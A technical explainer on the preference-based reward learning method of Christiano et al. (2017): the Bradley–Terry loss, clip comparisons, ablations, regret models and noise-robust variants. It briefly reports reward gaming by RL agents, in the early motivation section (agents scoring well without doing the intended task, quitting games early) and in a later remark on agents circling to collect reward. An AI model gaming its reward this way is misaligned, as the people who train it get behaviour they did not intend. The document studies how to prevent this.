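# The Bradley–Terry reward model and training procedure in Christiano et al. (2017)

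## The task, the human's answers and the three processes

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot body. After each action it receives a numerical score, the reward, and training gradually changes the agent so that it collects more reward. Normally a programmer has to write the rule that calculates the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) describes a method that doesn't need this rule. People were shown pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. A neural network learned to predict a reward from their answers, using a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The agent was then trained on the predicted reward with ordinary reinforcement learning.

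Christiano and his five co-authors placed their work in preference-based reinforcement learning, a field that two research groups had started independently in 2011. The term "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) came later. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note that researchers often cite the 2017 paper as a founding reference for RLHF, which has since become a standard way of training large language models to do what people want.

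At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels of a game screen or the joint angles of a robot, and sends back an action. The policy is the network that chooses the action from the observation. A trajectory is the whole sequence of observations and actions. In standard reinforcement learning the environment also supplies a reward at every step, and the aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of rewards over the trajectory, usually with later rewards discounted a little for each step of delay.

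### Goals that people can recognise but not write down

A suitable reward function can be hard to write. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but nobody knows exactly which function. A programmer can write a rough approximation, but an agent that maximises it often scores well without doing what the programmer intended. Kaufmann and colleagues list cases from earlier experiments, including agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards.

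OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post that accompanied the paper, gives a small example of the difficulty. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function to make a simulated one-legged robot do a backflip. Their formula multiplies a measure of backward roll by one plus three weighted terms: 0.3 times the height, 0.1 times a term for how hard the joints are working, and 0.05 times the backward slide. It worked, but they found the result much less elegant than the flip an agent learned from human comparisons. This is weak evidence about quality, because it is a single example judged by the people who built the rival method. It does show why writing a reward function is laborious, since someone has to guess how much each term matters to a good flip, whereas anyone can look at two attempts and pick the better one.

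Two families of methods learn from human demonstrations. Imitation learning copies the demonstrated behaviour, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain it. Both need someone who can perform the task, but people cannot easily demonstrate how to move a body with many joints and a shape unlike their own. A person also cannot provide the rewards by scoring every step, because deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

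Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks in which people can only recognise the right behaviour. They also wanted it to let non-experts teach the agent and to work on large problems with little human time.

### What the method took from earlier work

The basic plan, to learn what a person values from comparisons and then optimise it, follows two papers by a group at Inria and Université Paris-Sud. The first, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), was motivated by swarm robotics, where the desired behaviour is that of the whole swarm and an expert can neither write a reward for a single robot nor demonstrate its part. The agent demonstrates a complete trajectory, and the expert ranks it against the best one so far. The agent then updates its estimate of the expert's utility function and picks a new policy to demonstrate. The utility function is linear in its features, each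 of which is the fraction of time the trajectory spends in one cluster of sensor and motor readings. The experiments used two small simulated problems, driving an underpowered car out of a valley and choosing drug doses for a cancer patient, and a program emulated the expert in both. After about 15 rankings, the method performed as well as inverse reinforcement learning, which started from an expert demonstration.

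*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) added a model of the user's mistakes and extended the tests to balancing a pole, riding a simulated bicycle and making a small humanoid robot reach a target posture. It kept the linear utility and the long demonstrations.

The form of the question came from *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012), which presented the expert with two short trajectories that began in the same state. These lasted about ten steps in most of the tasks and 300 steps, or a few seconds of riding, in the bicycle task. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli argued that short snippets are easier for a person to assess than whole solutions. Their method assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever snippet is closer to what that policy would have done. It then uses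 Bayesian inference to recover the target policy, without learning a reward function. Here too the expert was a program, and the tasks were four small benchmarks.

Akrour and colleagues described a drawback of each design in 2014. Long demonstrations make ranking errors more likely, while short ones that start from chosen states require someone to know in advance which states are worth looking at. Christiano and colleagues avoided both problems by cutting short clips from the agent's behavior during training. No one has to pick starting states, and the method does not need a simulator that can be set to an arbitrary state. However, the two clips in a pair generally begin in different situations, so one may look better only because the agent was better placed at the start. Christiano and colleagues tried to correct for this by telling raters to ignore how the agent had got into its situation.

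The second change was to the reward model. Christiano and colleagues describe the features in all this earlier work as hand-coded, which is accurate for Wilson and colleagues but somewhat inaccurate for *APRIL*, whose features came from automatic clustering of the robot's own data. Both learned a function that was linear in a modest set of features. The 2017 method replaces it with a neural network that, for Atari games, works directly from screen images.

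The third change was to use feedback from real people, including contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. Others had trained agents from live human feedback before, notably W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone with their TAMER system, but on much simpler tasks. Christiano and colleagues say they used about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group but less than ten times as much human time, because each clip is so short. The time figure can only be an estimate, because a program did much of the ranking in the earlier experiments.

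### One query, and what the database keeps

A segment, or clip, is a run of k consecutive observations and actions:

σ = ((o₀, a₀), (o₁, a₁), …, (oₖ₋₁, aₖ₋₁))

In the robotics tasks, clips lasted 1.5 seconds, which was 15 to 60 time steps depending on the task. In the Atari games, they lasted 25 time steps, or about 1.7 seconds. The rater saw two clips side by side, with four buttons underneath. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's post about the work, includes a screenshot for the game Q*bert in which the buttons are labelled "left is better", "right is better", "it's a tie" and "can't tell". Raters could use the arrow keys to go faster.

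The instructions asked raters to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only events they could actually see. For example, they were to treat a clip as average play if it began after the agent had died, but as definitely bad if it showed the death. A tie meant that the clips looked about equally good. "Can't tell" was for clips that raters did not understand or could not evaluate, and the Atari instructions discouraged it unless they were really confused.

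Each usable answer becomes a triple (σ¹, σ², μ), where σ¹ and σ² are the two clips and μ is a probability distribution that splits the preference between them. With σ¹ as the left-hand clip, the four answers are handled as follows.

| Answer | Arrow key | μ(1), μ(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Left is better | left | 1, 0 |
| Right is better | right | 0, 1 |
| Tie | up | ½, ½ |
| Can't tell | down | nothing stored |

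The last two rows are easy to confuse. A tie trains the reward predictor to give the two clips similar totals, whereas "can't tell" gives no information about the clips, so the comparison is left out of the database. No answer records how strongly the rater preferred a clip, so the preferred clip gets a 1 and the other a 0 whether the difference is slight or large.

### Three processes running side by side

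The method maintains two networks, a policy π that maps observations to actions and a reward predictor r̂ that maps an observation and an action to a number. For Atari, the predictor takes the last four frames as input, without the action. Three processes use and update these networks.

1. The policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories. At every step r̂ supplies the reward, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts π to increase the total.
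2. A selection routine cuts pairs of clips from those trajectories and sends them to the human. It favours pairs on which several copies of the predictor disagree.
3. Supervised learning refits r̂ to the stored comparisons, so that clips with higher predicted totals are the ones people tended to choose.

The first process sends trajectories to the second, the second sends human comparisons to the third, and the third sends updated parameters of r̂ back to the first. None of the three uses the environment's reward, and the human never assigns numerical scores.

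In Christiano and colleagues' setup, the agent acts, the raters answer and the predictor trains asynchronously, so none of the three processes has to wait for another to finish. The generic algorithm in Kaufmann and colleagues' survey, by contrast, roughly alternates between reward learning and policy learning. The policy continues to train on the latest version of r̂ while a rater is still looking at clips, and by the time an answer arrives it may no longer behave as it did in those clips. The raters did not have to be there the whole time. Contractors signed up for slots in a spreadsheet, and if the server ran out of clips they waited a minute and refreshed the page. For the backflip, OpenAI reports that the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience while the evaluator put in less than one hour.

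"Asynchronous" here describes only the relation between these three processes. A2C, the algorithm that trains the Atari policies, is the synchronous version of a method with "asynchronous" in its name. The start of training is more sequential than the rest. The first comparisons come from a policy with random weights, and in the Atari games the predictor trains on them for 200 passes before the policy begins to learn, because a policy that starts with an untrained predictor might learn bad behavior that it never unlearns.

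Separate networks represent the goal and the behaviour, so either can be replaced. OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback* announces RL-Teacher, an open-source version of the system with a reward predictor that plugs into any agent, an example agent that offers a choice of three learning algorithms, and a web application for the raters.

### The test bed

Most of the experiments use tasks that already have a reward function, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure how well it did. Eight are simulated robotics tasks in the physics engine MuJoCo. In five (Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Cheetah and Ant), a robot must travel to the right. In Reacher, an arm must bring its tip to a target, and in the remaining two the agent must balance a single or a double pendulum. The other seven tasks are Atari games: BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

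An environment can reveal the goal even when the reward is hidden. If an episode ends whenever the robot falls over, for example, the agent can infer that falling matters. Christiano and colleagues therefore replaced such endings in the robotics tasks with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. They used black patches to cover the score in the Atari games and the speedometer in Enduro. They also removed the robotics tasks' penalty for large joint forces, which raters could not have seen in a video.

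Contractors received a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and they played each Atari game for five minutes before labelling it. An average query took them three to five seconds. The human-feedback runs used 700 queries for a robotics task and 5,500 for an Atari game, which took between half an hour and five hours. With two 25-step clips per query, the 5,500 Atari queries contained 275,000 steps, about 0.55% of the 50 million in a training run. This is consistent with the preprint's statement that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, but it is higher than the 0.1% in the abstract of the NIPS conference version.

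The raters were non-experts who worked from instructions. The instructions for Hopper gave priority to movement to the right and used height to break ties; those for Ant gave priority to standing upright. People who knew the true reward functions wrote these rules, so close agreement between human choices and the true reward is partly a product of good instructions. For Reacher and Cheetah, one of the authors did the labelling because time was short.

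Many of the experiments replace the human with a synthetic oracle, a program that reads the true reward of both clips and immediately prefers the one with the higher partial return, which is the undiscounted sum of reward over the clip's steps. In the paper's terms, these preferences are generated by a reward function r. When the two sums are equal, the oracle reports a tie. Ties are fairly common in Atari games, where many clips contain no scoring, although the authors say that ties never made up a large majority of the data.

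Querying the oracle is free, so Christiano and colleagues could repeat each experiment with it, and they averaged five runs per robotics task and three per game. Unlike a person, the oracle makes no mistakes and never answers "can't tell". They did only one run per task with human raters, so there is no way to tell how much of any difference between human and synthetic labels is due to chance.

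## How choices become rewards: the Bradley–Terry model over summed rewards

The database of clip pairs and answers contains no rewards. To infer rewards from it, Christiano and colleagues needed a formula relating the number the predictor gives each step to the probability that a person picks one clip over another. They used the Bradley–Terry model, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons.

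### Scores from wins and losses

Bradley and Terry's model gives every item i a positive strength uᵢ. The probability that i beats j is its share of the two strengths:

P(i beats j) = uᵢ / (uᵢ + uⱼ)

An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. If each strength is the exponential of a score, u = exp(s), the same formula becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

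This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, which equals the log-odds of a win. Under the choice rule R. Duncan Luce published in 1959, people pick each of any number of options with probability proportional to its strength. With two options, this rule reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. Arpad Elo's chess ratings work in the same way. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so one unit of score in the formula above equals about 174 Elo points.

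*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to the formula, in which the randomness in choices comes from raters' errors. Every option has a fixed value, and each rater adds a personal error to each value and picks the option with the higher result. If the difference between the two errors has a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry model, while a normal distribution gives an older model by L. L. Thurstone with nearly the same curve. The exact curve therefore matters much less than the assumptions that each option has one fixed value and that errors follow the same distribution for every pair.

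Chess players and sports teams meet many opponents, so a statistician can estimate a separate score for each. Sun and colleagues mention a public chatbot leaderboard that ranked 130 models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average. But a video clip typically appears in only one comparison, so its score has to come from its content. Statisticians had already begun in the 1970s to model scores as weighted sums of known features, which let them score a team that had not yet played. Christiano and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a neural network and applied it to every step of the clip.

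### Equation 1 and its loss

Equation 1 of the 2017 paper makes the clip's score the sum of its predicted rewards:

P̂[σ¹ ≻ σ²] = exp(Σₜ r̂(o¹ₜ, a¹ₜ)) / [exp(Σₜ r̂(o¹ₜ, a¹ₜ)) + exp(Σₜ r̂(o²ₜ, a²ₜ))]

σ¹ ≻ σ² means the human prefers the first clip, and P̂ is the predicted probability of that. R̂¹ and R̂² denote the two sums, which are the predicted partial returns. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(R̂¹) gives the logistic function of R̂¹ − R̂².

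Training looks for the r̂ that makes the recorded answers as probable as possible. It minimises the cross-entropy loss over the database D:

loss(r̂) = −Σ [μ(1) log P̂[σ¹ ≻ σ²] + μ(2) log P̂[σ² ≻ σ¹]]

Together the two formulas are logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. If r̂ were a weighted sum of features, R̂¹ − R̂² would be the same weighted sum applied to the difference between the two clips' feature totals, and any statistics package could fit the weights. Using a neural network changes only how r̂ depends on the observations. The regression has no intercept, so swapping the clips swaps the probabilities, and the model cannot represent a rater who favours the left-hand side of the screen. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still presents the formula and loss as the standard framework for learning rewards from preferences.

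Take two clips of three steps each. The predictor gives the steps of the first 1, 3 and 1, and those of the second 0, 2 and 0. The totals are 5 and 2, so

P̂[σ¹ ≻ σ²] = e⁵ / (e⁵ + e²) = 148.4 / 155.8 ≈ 0.953

The loss depends on the rater's answer. The last column gives the slope of the loss with respect to R̂¹, which determines how training changes the rewards.

| Answer | μ(1), μ(2) | Loss | Slope for R̂¹ |
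|---|---|---|---|
| First clip is better | 1, 0 | −log 0.953 ≈ 0.049 | −0.047 |
| Second clip is better | 0, 1 | −log 0.047 ≈ 3.049 | +0.953 |
| Tie | ½, ½ | average of the two ≈ 1.549 | +0.453 |

The loss is close to zero for an expected answer and about sixty times as large for a surprising one. For a tie, the loss is at least log 2, or 0.693, even when the predictor gives both clips the same total.

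### How one answer reaches a single step

The slopes in the table come from a short derivation. Let d = R̂¹ − R̂². Differentiating the loss for one comparison gives

∂loss/∂d = P̂[σ¹ ≻ σ²] − μ(1)

which is the predicted probability minus the recorded one. Since R̂¹ is a plain sum, raising the reward of any step in the first clip by a small amount raises d by that same amount. Every step of the first clip therefore has the slope P̂ − μ(1), and every step of the second has its negative. In the example, if the rater prefers the second clip, training pushes all three rewards in the first clip down with a strength of 0.953 and all three in the second up with the same strength. The step with reward 3 gets no more of the push than its neighbours.

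A single answer thus doesn't show which moment decided it. Training can identify that moment only because the predictor uses the same parameters for every clip. Suppose that in Pong the preferred clip shows the agent winning a point and the other shows only idle play. The idle frames in the two clips look alike, so the upward and downward adjustments to their predicted rewards largely cancel, while the predicted reward for the winning frame rises. The frames just before the point, with the ball flying past the opponent, also occur only in the preferred clip. Their predicted rewards rise as much as the winning frame's until other comparisons include a similar shot that the opponent returns.

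This spread of credit to earlier steps may even help the policy. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the robotics agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, and Christiano and colleagues suggest that the predictor had learned to reward behaviour that usually comes before high reward. The drawback is the number of answers needed. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, estimates that preference feedback yields only a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time.

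### What the formula assumes about the rater

Equation 1 has no discounting, so an event counts the same at the start of a clip as at the end. Christiano and colleagues say this could be read as modelling a human who doesn't mind when things happen, and that explicit discounting, or inferring the human's own discount function, would also be reasonable. The choice makes little difference for clips this short. The Atari policies discount later rewards by 1% per step, and at that rate the last step of a 25-step clip would still count 79% as much as the first.

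Additivity is a stronger assumption about the rater. It requires a clip's value to be the sum of separate values for its steps, with no bonus for a pattern that only the whole clip shows. Some of the contractors' instructions fit this assumption even though they seem to require judging the clip as a whole. Raters of the Reacher arm, for example, had to rank a clip in which the arm was partly near the target and partly far from it below one in which it stayed at a middling distance. A sum reproduces this ranking if the penalty grows faster than the distance. The rule for Hopper, which put rightward movement first and used height only to break ties, is harder to fit. A sum can only approximate this strict order of priorities, by giving rightward movement a much larger weight than height.

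Under the formula, the chance of an unexpected answer also depends only on the difference in totals. The clip with the higher total has a 0.953 chance of being preferred whether the totals are 105 and 102 or 5 and 2, however confusing the footage is. As the difference grows, the predicted error rate falls towards zero. This is unrealistic, so the actual algorithm also assumes that a fixed share of answers are random. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, notes more generally that the formula assumes a rater whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that other kinds of irrationality or bias could lead to poor inference.

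These errors are useful because they are the only record of how much better one clip is than another. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 95% of the time, the inferred reward gap between B and C is about three times the gap between A and B. A rater who never errs reveals only the order of the clips. The synthetic oracle is such a rater, because it always picks the clip with the higher summed reward, while the model assumes some randomness in each choice. Ibarz and colleagues, who also relied mainly on an oracle, noted that rewards of 10 and 11 produce the same label as rewards of 10 and 100. The predictor can learn the difference only from comparisons that involve intermediate rewards.

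*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can change which behaviour is best. An agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble that is equally likely to lose 10 or win some amount. An error-free rater prefers the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss, whether the win is worth 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only at 11. A rater who followed Equation 1 would in principle reveal the difference, by choosing the safe outcome over the win about 12 times in 100,000 when the win is worth 9 and about 2 times when it is worth 11. No realistic number of queries could detect that, so here too the information would have to come from pairs closer in value.

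The oracle's strict labels did limited harm in practice. The driving game Enduro awards points continuously, so two nearly identical clips can differ by one point and still get a strict label. Ibarz and colleagues found that the predictor failed to separate many such pairs, and its loss stayed at more than four times the theoretical minimum. The predictor still learned the important events, such as crashes. Its rewards correlated closely with the game score, and the agent learned to play well.

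### Totals instead of comparisons, frames instead of clips

Two of the 2017 ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component, are relevant to Equation 1. In the "target" ablation, the oracle gave the true total reward of each clip, and the predictor learned to match these totals by minimising the squared error. Comparisons worked much better than totals on the robotics tasks, even though totals contain strictly more information, since two clips' totals are enough to work out which is higher.

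Christiano and colleagues think the likely reason is that the scale of the rewards varies a great deal in these tasks. Squared error then depends mostly on the largest totals, whereas the logistic loss levels off once the predictor gets the order right. They did not report a run with rescaled totals, which would have tested this. In the Atari games they had clipped the rewards, so the predictor effectively only had to learn their sign. There the two kinds of label gave significantly different results in individual games, but neither was consistently better. The experiment did not test whether people can give usable scores. Christiano and colleagues also chose comparisons because they had found people much more consistent when comparing than when scoring.

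The "no segments" ablation cut each clip to a single time step, which removes the problem of dividing credit among steps. Performance was still much worse on some tasks, and the researchers concluded that single frames would need significantly more comparisons to match the results with clips. One plausible reason is that single-step clips cover less behavior, since 700 comparisons include only 1,400 steps, compared with between 21,000 and 84,000 for the usual robotics clips. The researchers ran this test only on the robotics tasks because the Atari predictor needs several consecutive frames.

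Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame, so Christiano and colleagues chose the clip length based on how much time raters needed. Raters took a while just to understand a very short clip, but beyond a certain length, their time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. Christiano and colleagues aimed for the shortest clip in that range.

### Do people judge what happened or how well the agent chose?

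The model assumes that people compare what the agent gained during each clip, which Knox and colleagues dispute. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In a second clip, a car in the same danger swerves and escapes with a scrape. Only the second clip contains any damage, so its partial return is lower and Equation 1 predicts a preference for the first, although most people would presumably prefer the second.

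Their alternative is regret, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. Let V*(s) be the total reward that an optimal policy would expect to collect from state s onwards. When actions have predictable effects,

regret(σ) = V*(first state) − [sum of rewards in σ + V*(last state)]

Suppose every move in a maze gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the exit. A clip with two moves towards the exit and a clip with two moves away from it both have a partial return of −2. The first has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because the agent has wasted two moves and needs two more to return to where it started. The regret model replaces each clip's partial return in Equation 1 with its negative regret and keeps the same loss.

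Part of the case for regret is a proof by Knox and colleagues that, given unlimited answers about every possible pair, choices based on regret always determine a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. Choices based on partial return may not do so if the rater never errs, as in the gamble, or if episodes can end early. In the maze, changing the reward per move from −1 to +1 adds the same amount to clips of equal length, so preferences between them don't change, but an agent that sought the exit would now avoid it. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem because they had removed early endings for another reason.

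Knox and colleagues also tested both models on human preferences. They taught online workers the rules and rewards of a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, then collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. Assigning 50% to every answer gives an average loss of 0.69. The partial return model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which means they gave the observed answers a typical probability of 54% and 57%. The regret model fits better, but neither predicts these people's answers well. With few preferences, rewards learned with the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned with the partial return model. With larger sets, both always led to near-optimal behaviour.

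It is unclear how far this applies to the 2017 raters, who were told to judge only what they could see in the clip. Ibarz and colleagues gave their contractors the same instruction. A rater who follows it strictly will ignore the wall just beyond the end of the clip, as Equation 1 requires.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used similar grid games to test whether instructions can change how people judge. They tried to steer people towards one model or the other and compared them with a control group. They checked how well the intended model fitted the answers, and whether the reward learned from those answers led to near-optimal behaviour more often.

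| Intervention | People per group | Steering towards partial return | Steering towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing each clip's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | better fit, better reward | better fit, better reward |
| Training people to calculate it | 10 | better fit, worse reward | better fit, better reward |
| Training in one game, answers in another | 10 | better fit, better reward | no change in fit, better reward |
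| Changing the question | 9 | slightly better fit, better reward | no significant change in fit, better reward |

The last row comes closest to what Christiano and colleagues did. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers only slightly towards partial return. When people trained in one game and answered in another, the training did not fully overcome their habits. The regret model still fitted the untrained group better than the partial return model fitted the group trained on it. The 2017 instructions were longer than a single question and may have had more effect, but Christiano and colleagues did not test which model fitted their raters. The "worse reward" in the second row, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to the identifiability problems of partial return, is a reason not to treat obedience as the goal.

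In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation of why the method worked if the 2017 raters did judge by regret. Negative regret is also a sum over steps, where each term is the optimal advantage, which is zero for a best action and negative for any other. Training on regret-based answers with the usual loss therefore produces an estimate of the advantage, which the algorithm then uses as a reward. With a perfect estimate, the optimal policies stay the same, and learning becomes easier because each step's reward indicates whether the action was optimal. If an imperfect estimate gives the best action in some state a value other than zero, the agent may collect more reward by going round in circles.

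A weakness of the regret model is that raters must know what optimal play looks like to judge departures from it. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) proposes as a compromise that people add the clip's rewards to a rough estimate of how the agent they are watching will do afterwards. This would explain why someone prefers an agent approaching a goal to one moving away from it at the same average distance, and it does not require the rater to know the best strategy.

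### When no reward function fits the choices

Training returns a reward function even if people follow none of these models. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough predictor, minimising the loss finds the Bradley–Terry model whose probabilities are closest to the true choice frequencies. Closeness here means a low Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over pairs according to how often each appears in the data.

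That weighting can change the fitted scores. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time. No set of scores can produce this cycle. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the best fit gives A, B and C the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. If nobody compares C with A, the scores fit the other two pairs perfectly and predict that people prefer A to C 94% of the time, when they actually do so 20% of the time. In the 2017 method, the policy's behaviour and the selection routine determine which pairs people see, so when the model is wrong they also affect which reward is learned.

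Pukdee and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial data. They altered a set of Bradley–Terry preferences so that no scores could reproduce them, but kept the closest-fitting scores the same. With 131,072 comparisons, training approached those scores for both the original and altered preferences. The average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 for the altered ones. More data cannot remove the part of the larger error that comes from fitting a Bradley–Terry model to preferences it cannot represent.

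Language-model training usually keeps the loss but drops the sum over steps. The reward model takes a prompt and a complete response and returns a single score, and the difference between the scores of two responses goes into the logistic function. In terms of Equation 1, each response is a clip of length one, so the model no longer has to divide credit among words or assume that value adds up within a response. Sun and colleagues argue that the Bradley–Terry form is not necessary here, because a reward model only has to rank responses correctly to pick the best one, and an ordinary classifier can learn to do that. The agents of 2017 needed more than a ranking of clips. Reinforcement learning adds up the rewards of single steps over a whole trajectory, so a large gain can outweigh several small losses only if the predictor gets their sizes roughly right.

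## Wrong labels and uncertain rewards: the 10% assumption, the ensemble and the choice of queries

A reward predictor that learns from a few hundred or a few thousand answers faces two kinds of uncertainty. First, an answer may not reflect the rater's preference, because the rater pressed the wrong button. Second, even if every answer is right, there may be too few to determine the reward, so quite different reward functions can fit them equally well. More answers reduce the second kind of uncertainty, but a careless rater keeps making mistakes. Christiano and colleagues addressed the first by changing Equation 1 to allow for random answers. They addressed the second by training an ensemble of predictors, and they also used the ensemble's disagreement to choose which clips to show the human.

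### A fixed share of random answers

The allowance assumes that the human picks a side uniformly at random on 10% of queries and follows Equation 1 on the rest. A random pick favours the first clip half the time, so the predicted probability becomes

P̂ₑ = 0.9 P̂ + 0.1 × ½ = 0.9 P̂ + 0.05

The 2017 paper describes the assumption in words, and Ibarz and colleagues, who kept it, write out the formula. For the earlier pair of clips, with totals of 5 and 2, the assumption lowers the probability from 0.953 to 0.907. The probability stays between 0.05 and 0.95 however large the difference in totals, so the predicted error rate no longer falls to zero on obvious pairs.

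The allowance matters most when an answer contradicts the predictor. Suppose the first clip's predicted total is higher by d, but the rater picks the second. The loss is −log(0.05 + 0.9(1 − P̂)), which can never exceed log 20, or about 3.0. Its slope with respect to d is

0.9 P̂(1 − P̂) / (0.05 + 0.9(1 − P̂))

As d grows, P̂ approaches 1 and the numerator shrinks to zero, while the denominator never drops below 0.05, so the slope approaches zero. Under the unadjusted formula, the slope is P̂, which approaches 1.

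| d | Loss, Equation 1 | Loss with allowance | Slope, Equation 1 | Slope with allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.23 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 3.05 | 2.38 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 5.01 | 2.88 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 2.99 | 1.00 | 0.001 |

With the allowance, the slope peaks at 0.63 when d is about 1.5. Mildly surprising labels still correct the predictor, but very surprising ones have little effect. The formula treats mistaken labels and justified corrections alike, so if the predictor is badly wrong about a pair, one correct label barely changes it. The error then has to shrink through regularisation or through comparisons with smaller predicted differences.

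The 10% allowance also changes the reward difference that the model fits to a given preference rate. If people prefer one clip to another 90% of the time, Equation 1 implies a difference of 2.2. With the allowance, P̂ must be 0.85/0.9, or 0.944, which implies a difference of 2.8. A 95% preference implies a difference of 2.9 under Equation 1 and an infinite difference with the allowance.

Label smoothing is similar, but it applies the arithmetic to the recorded answer instead of the prediction, so a 1 becomes 0.95 and a 0 becomes 0.05. When an answer contradicts the prediction, the slope of the loss is then P̂ − 0.05, which approaches 0.95 as d grows, and the loss has no upper limit. Unlike the 2017 allowance, smoothing also penalises confidence when the rater agrees with the predictor, because any difference above 2.9 gives a probability higher than the target of 0.95.

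Many later experiments simulate mistakes by flipping a fixed share of labels. A random answer matches the intended label half the time, so flipping 10% of labels is equivalent to answering at random 20% of the time, which gives a predicted probability of 0.8 P̂ + 0.1. The 2017 assumption of 10% random answers is equivalent to flipping 5% of labels.

### How often raters err, and how much it matters

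Ibarz and colleagues observed mistake rates of 5 to 10% among their contractors. A random response is wrong half the time, so if the mistakes are treated as flipped labels, these rates correspond to random-response rates of 10 to 20%. The 10% assumed in the 2017 paper is at the optimistic end of that range. The comparison is rough, since some mistakes presumably fell on nearly equal clips, where Equation 1 already accounts for them.

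They then mislabelled a share of the synthetic oracle's answers and trained new agents. Error rates similar to the contractors' had little effect in most games but significantly hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Rewards are rare in that game and most pairs of clips contain none, which may be why each wrong label does more harm there. The loss in these runs included the 10% allowance, so they cannot show how much it helped.

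The 2017 ablations cannot show whether the 10% allowance helps, because none of them removes it and all of them use an oracle that never errs. The runs with real people give only weak evidence of how much labelling errors hurt performance. In the Atari games, human labels often did about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues list labelling errors as one possible cause of this gap, along with inconsistency between contractors and their uneven pace of work.

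*B-Pref* tested the plain loss, without the allowance for errors, on four simulated robotics tasks with several kinds of simulated teacher. One learner was a reimplementation of the 2017 method with PPO, a newer policy-training algorithm. The other was PEBBLE, a 2021 successor in which the agent explores before the first query. Both often performed poorly when the teacher flipped 10% of labels. They also struggled when the teacher's answers followed Equation 1 exactly, including its randomness. Even with a correct model of the noise, a learner can do poorly, because noisy answers carry less information and it needs more of them.

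*B-Pref* also tests a remedy that it attributes to the 2017 paper, but the formula it gives modifies the label, so it actually tests label smoothing. The gains were marginal. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested smoothing under harsher conditions, with 30% of labels flipped, against other ways of making PEBBLE robust. The table gives average returns for Walker and Quadruped and success rates for the other two tasks.

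| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| with label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| with absolute-error loss | 453 | 246 | 71% | 18% |
| with truncated cross-entropy | 548 | 234 | 36% | 20% |
| dropping the labels with the highest loss | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

Smoothing barely helped. The absolute-error loss and the truncated cross-entropy, which keeps only the first four terms of the logarithm's series, did better on every task, although results varied widely between runs. Both limit the loss for an answer that contradicts the model's prediction, and in both the slope shrinks as the contradiction grows. The 10% assumption gives the 2017 loss the same two properties, so these results are indirect evidence for the assumption. None of these studies tested it against the plain loss.

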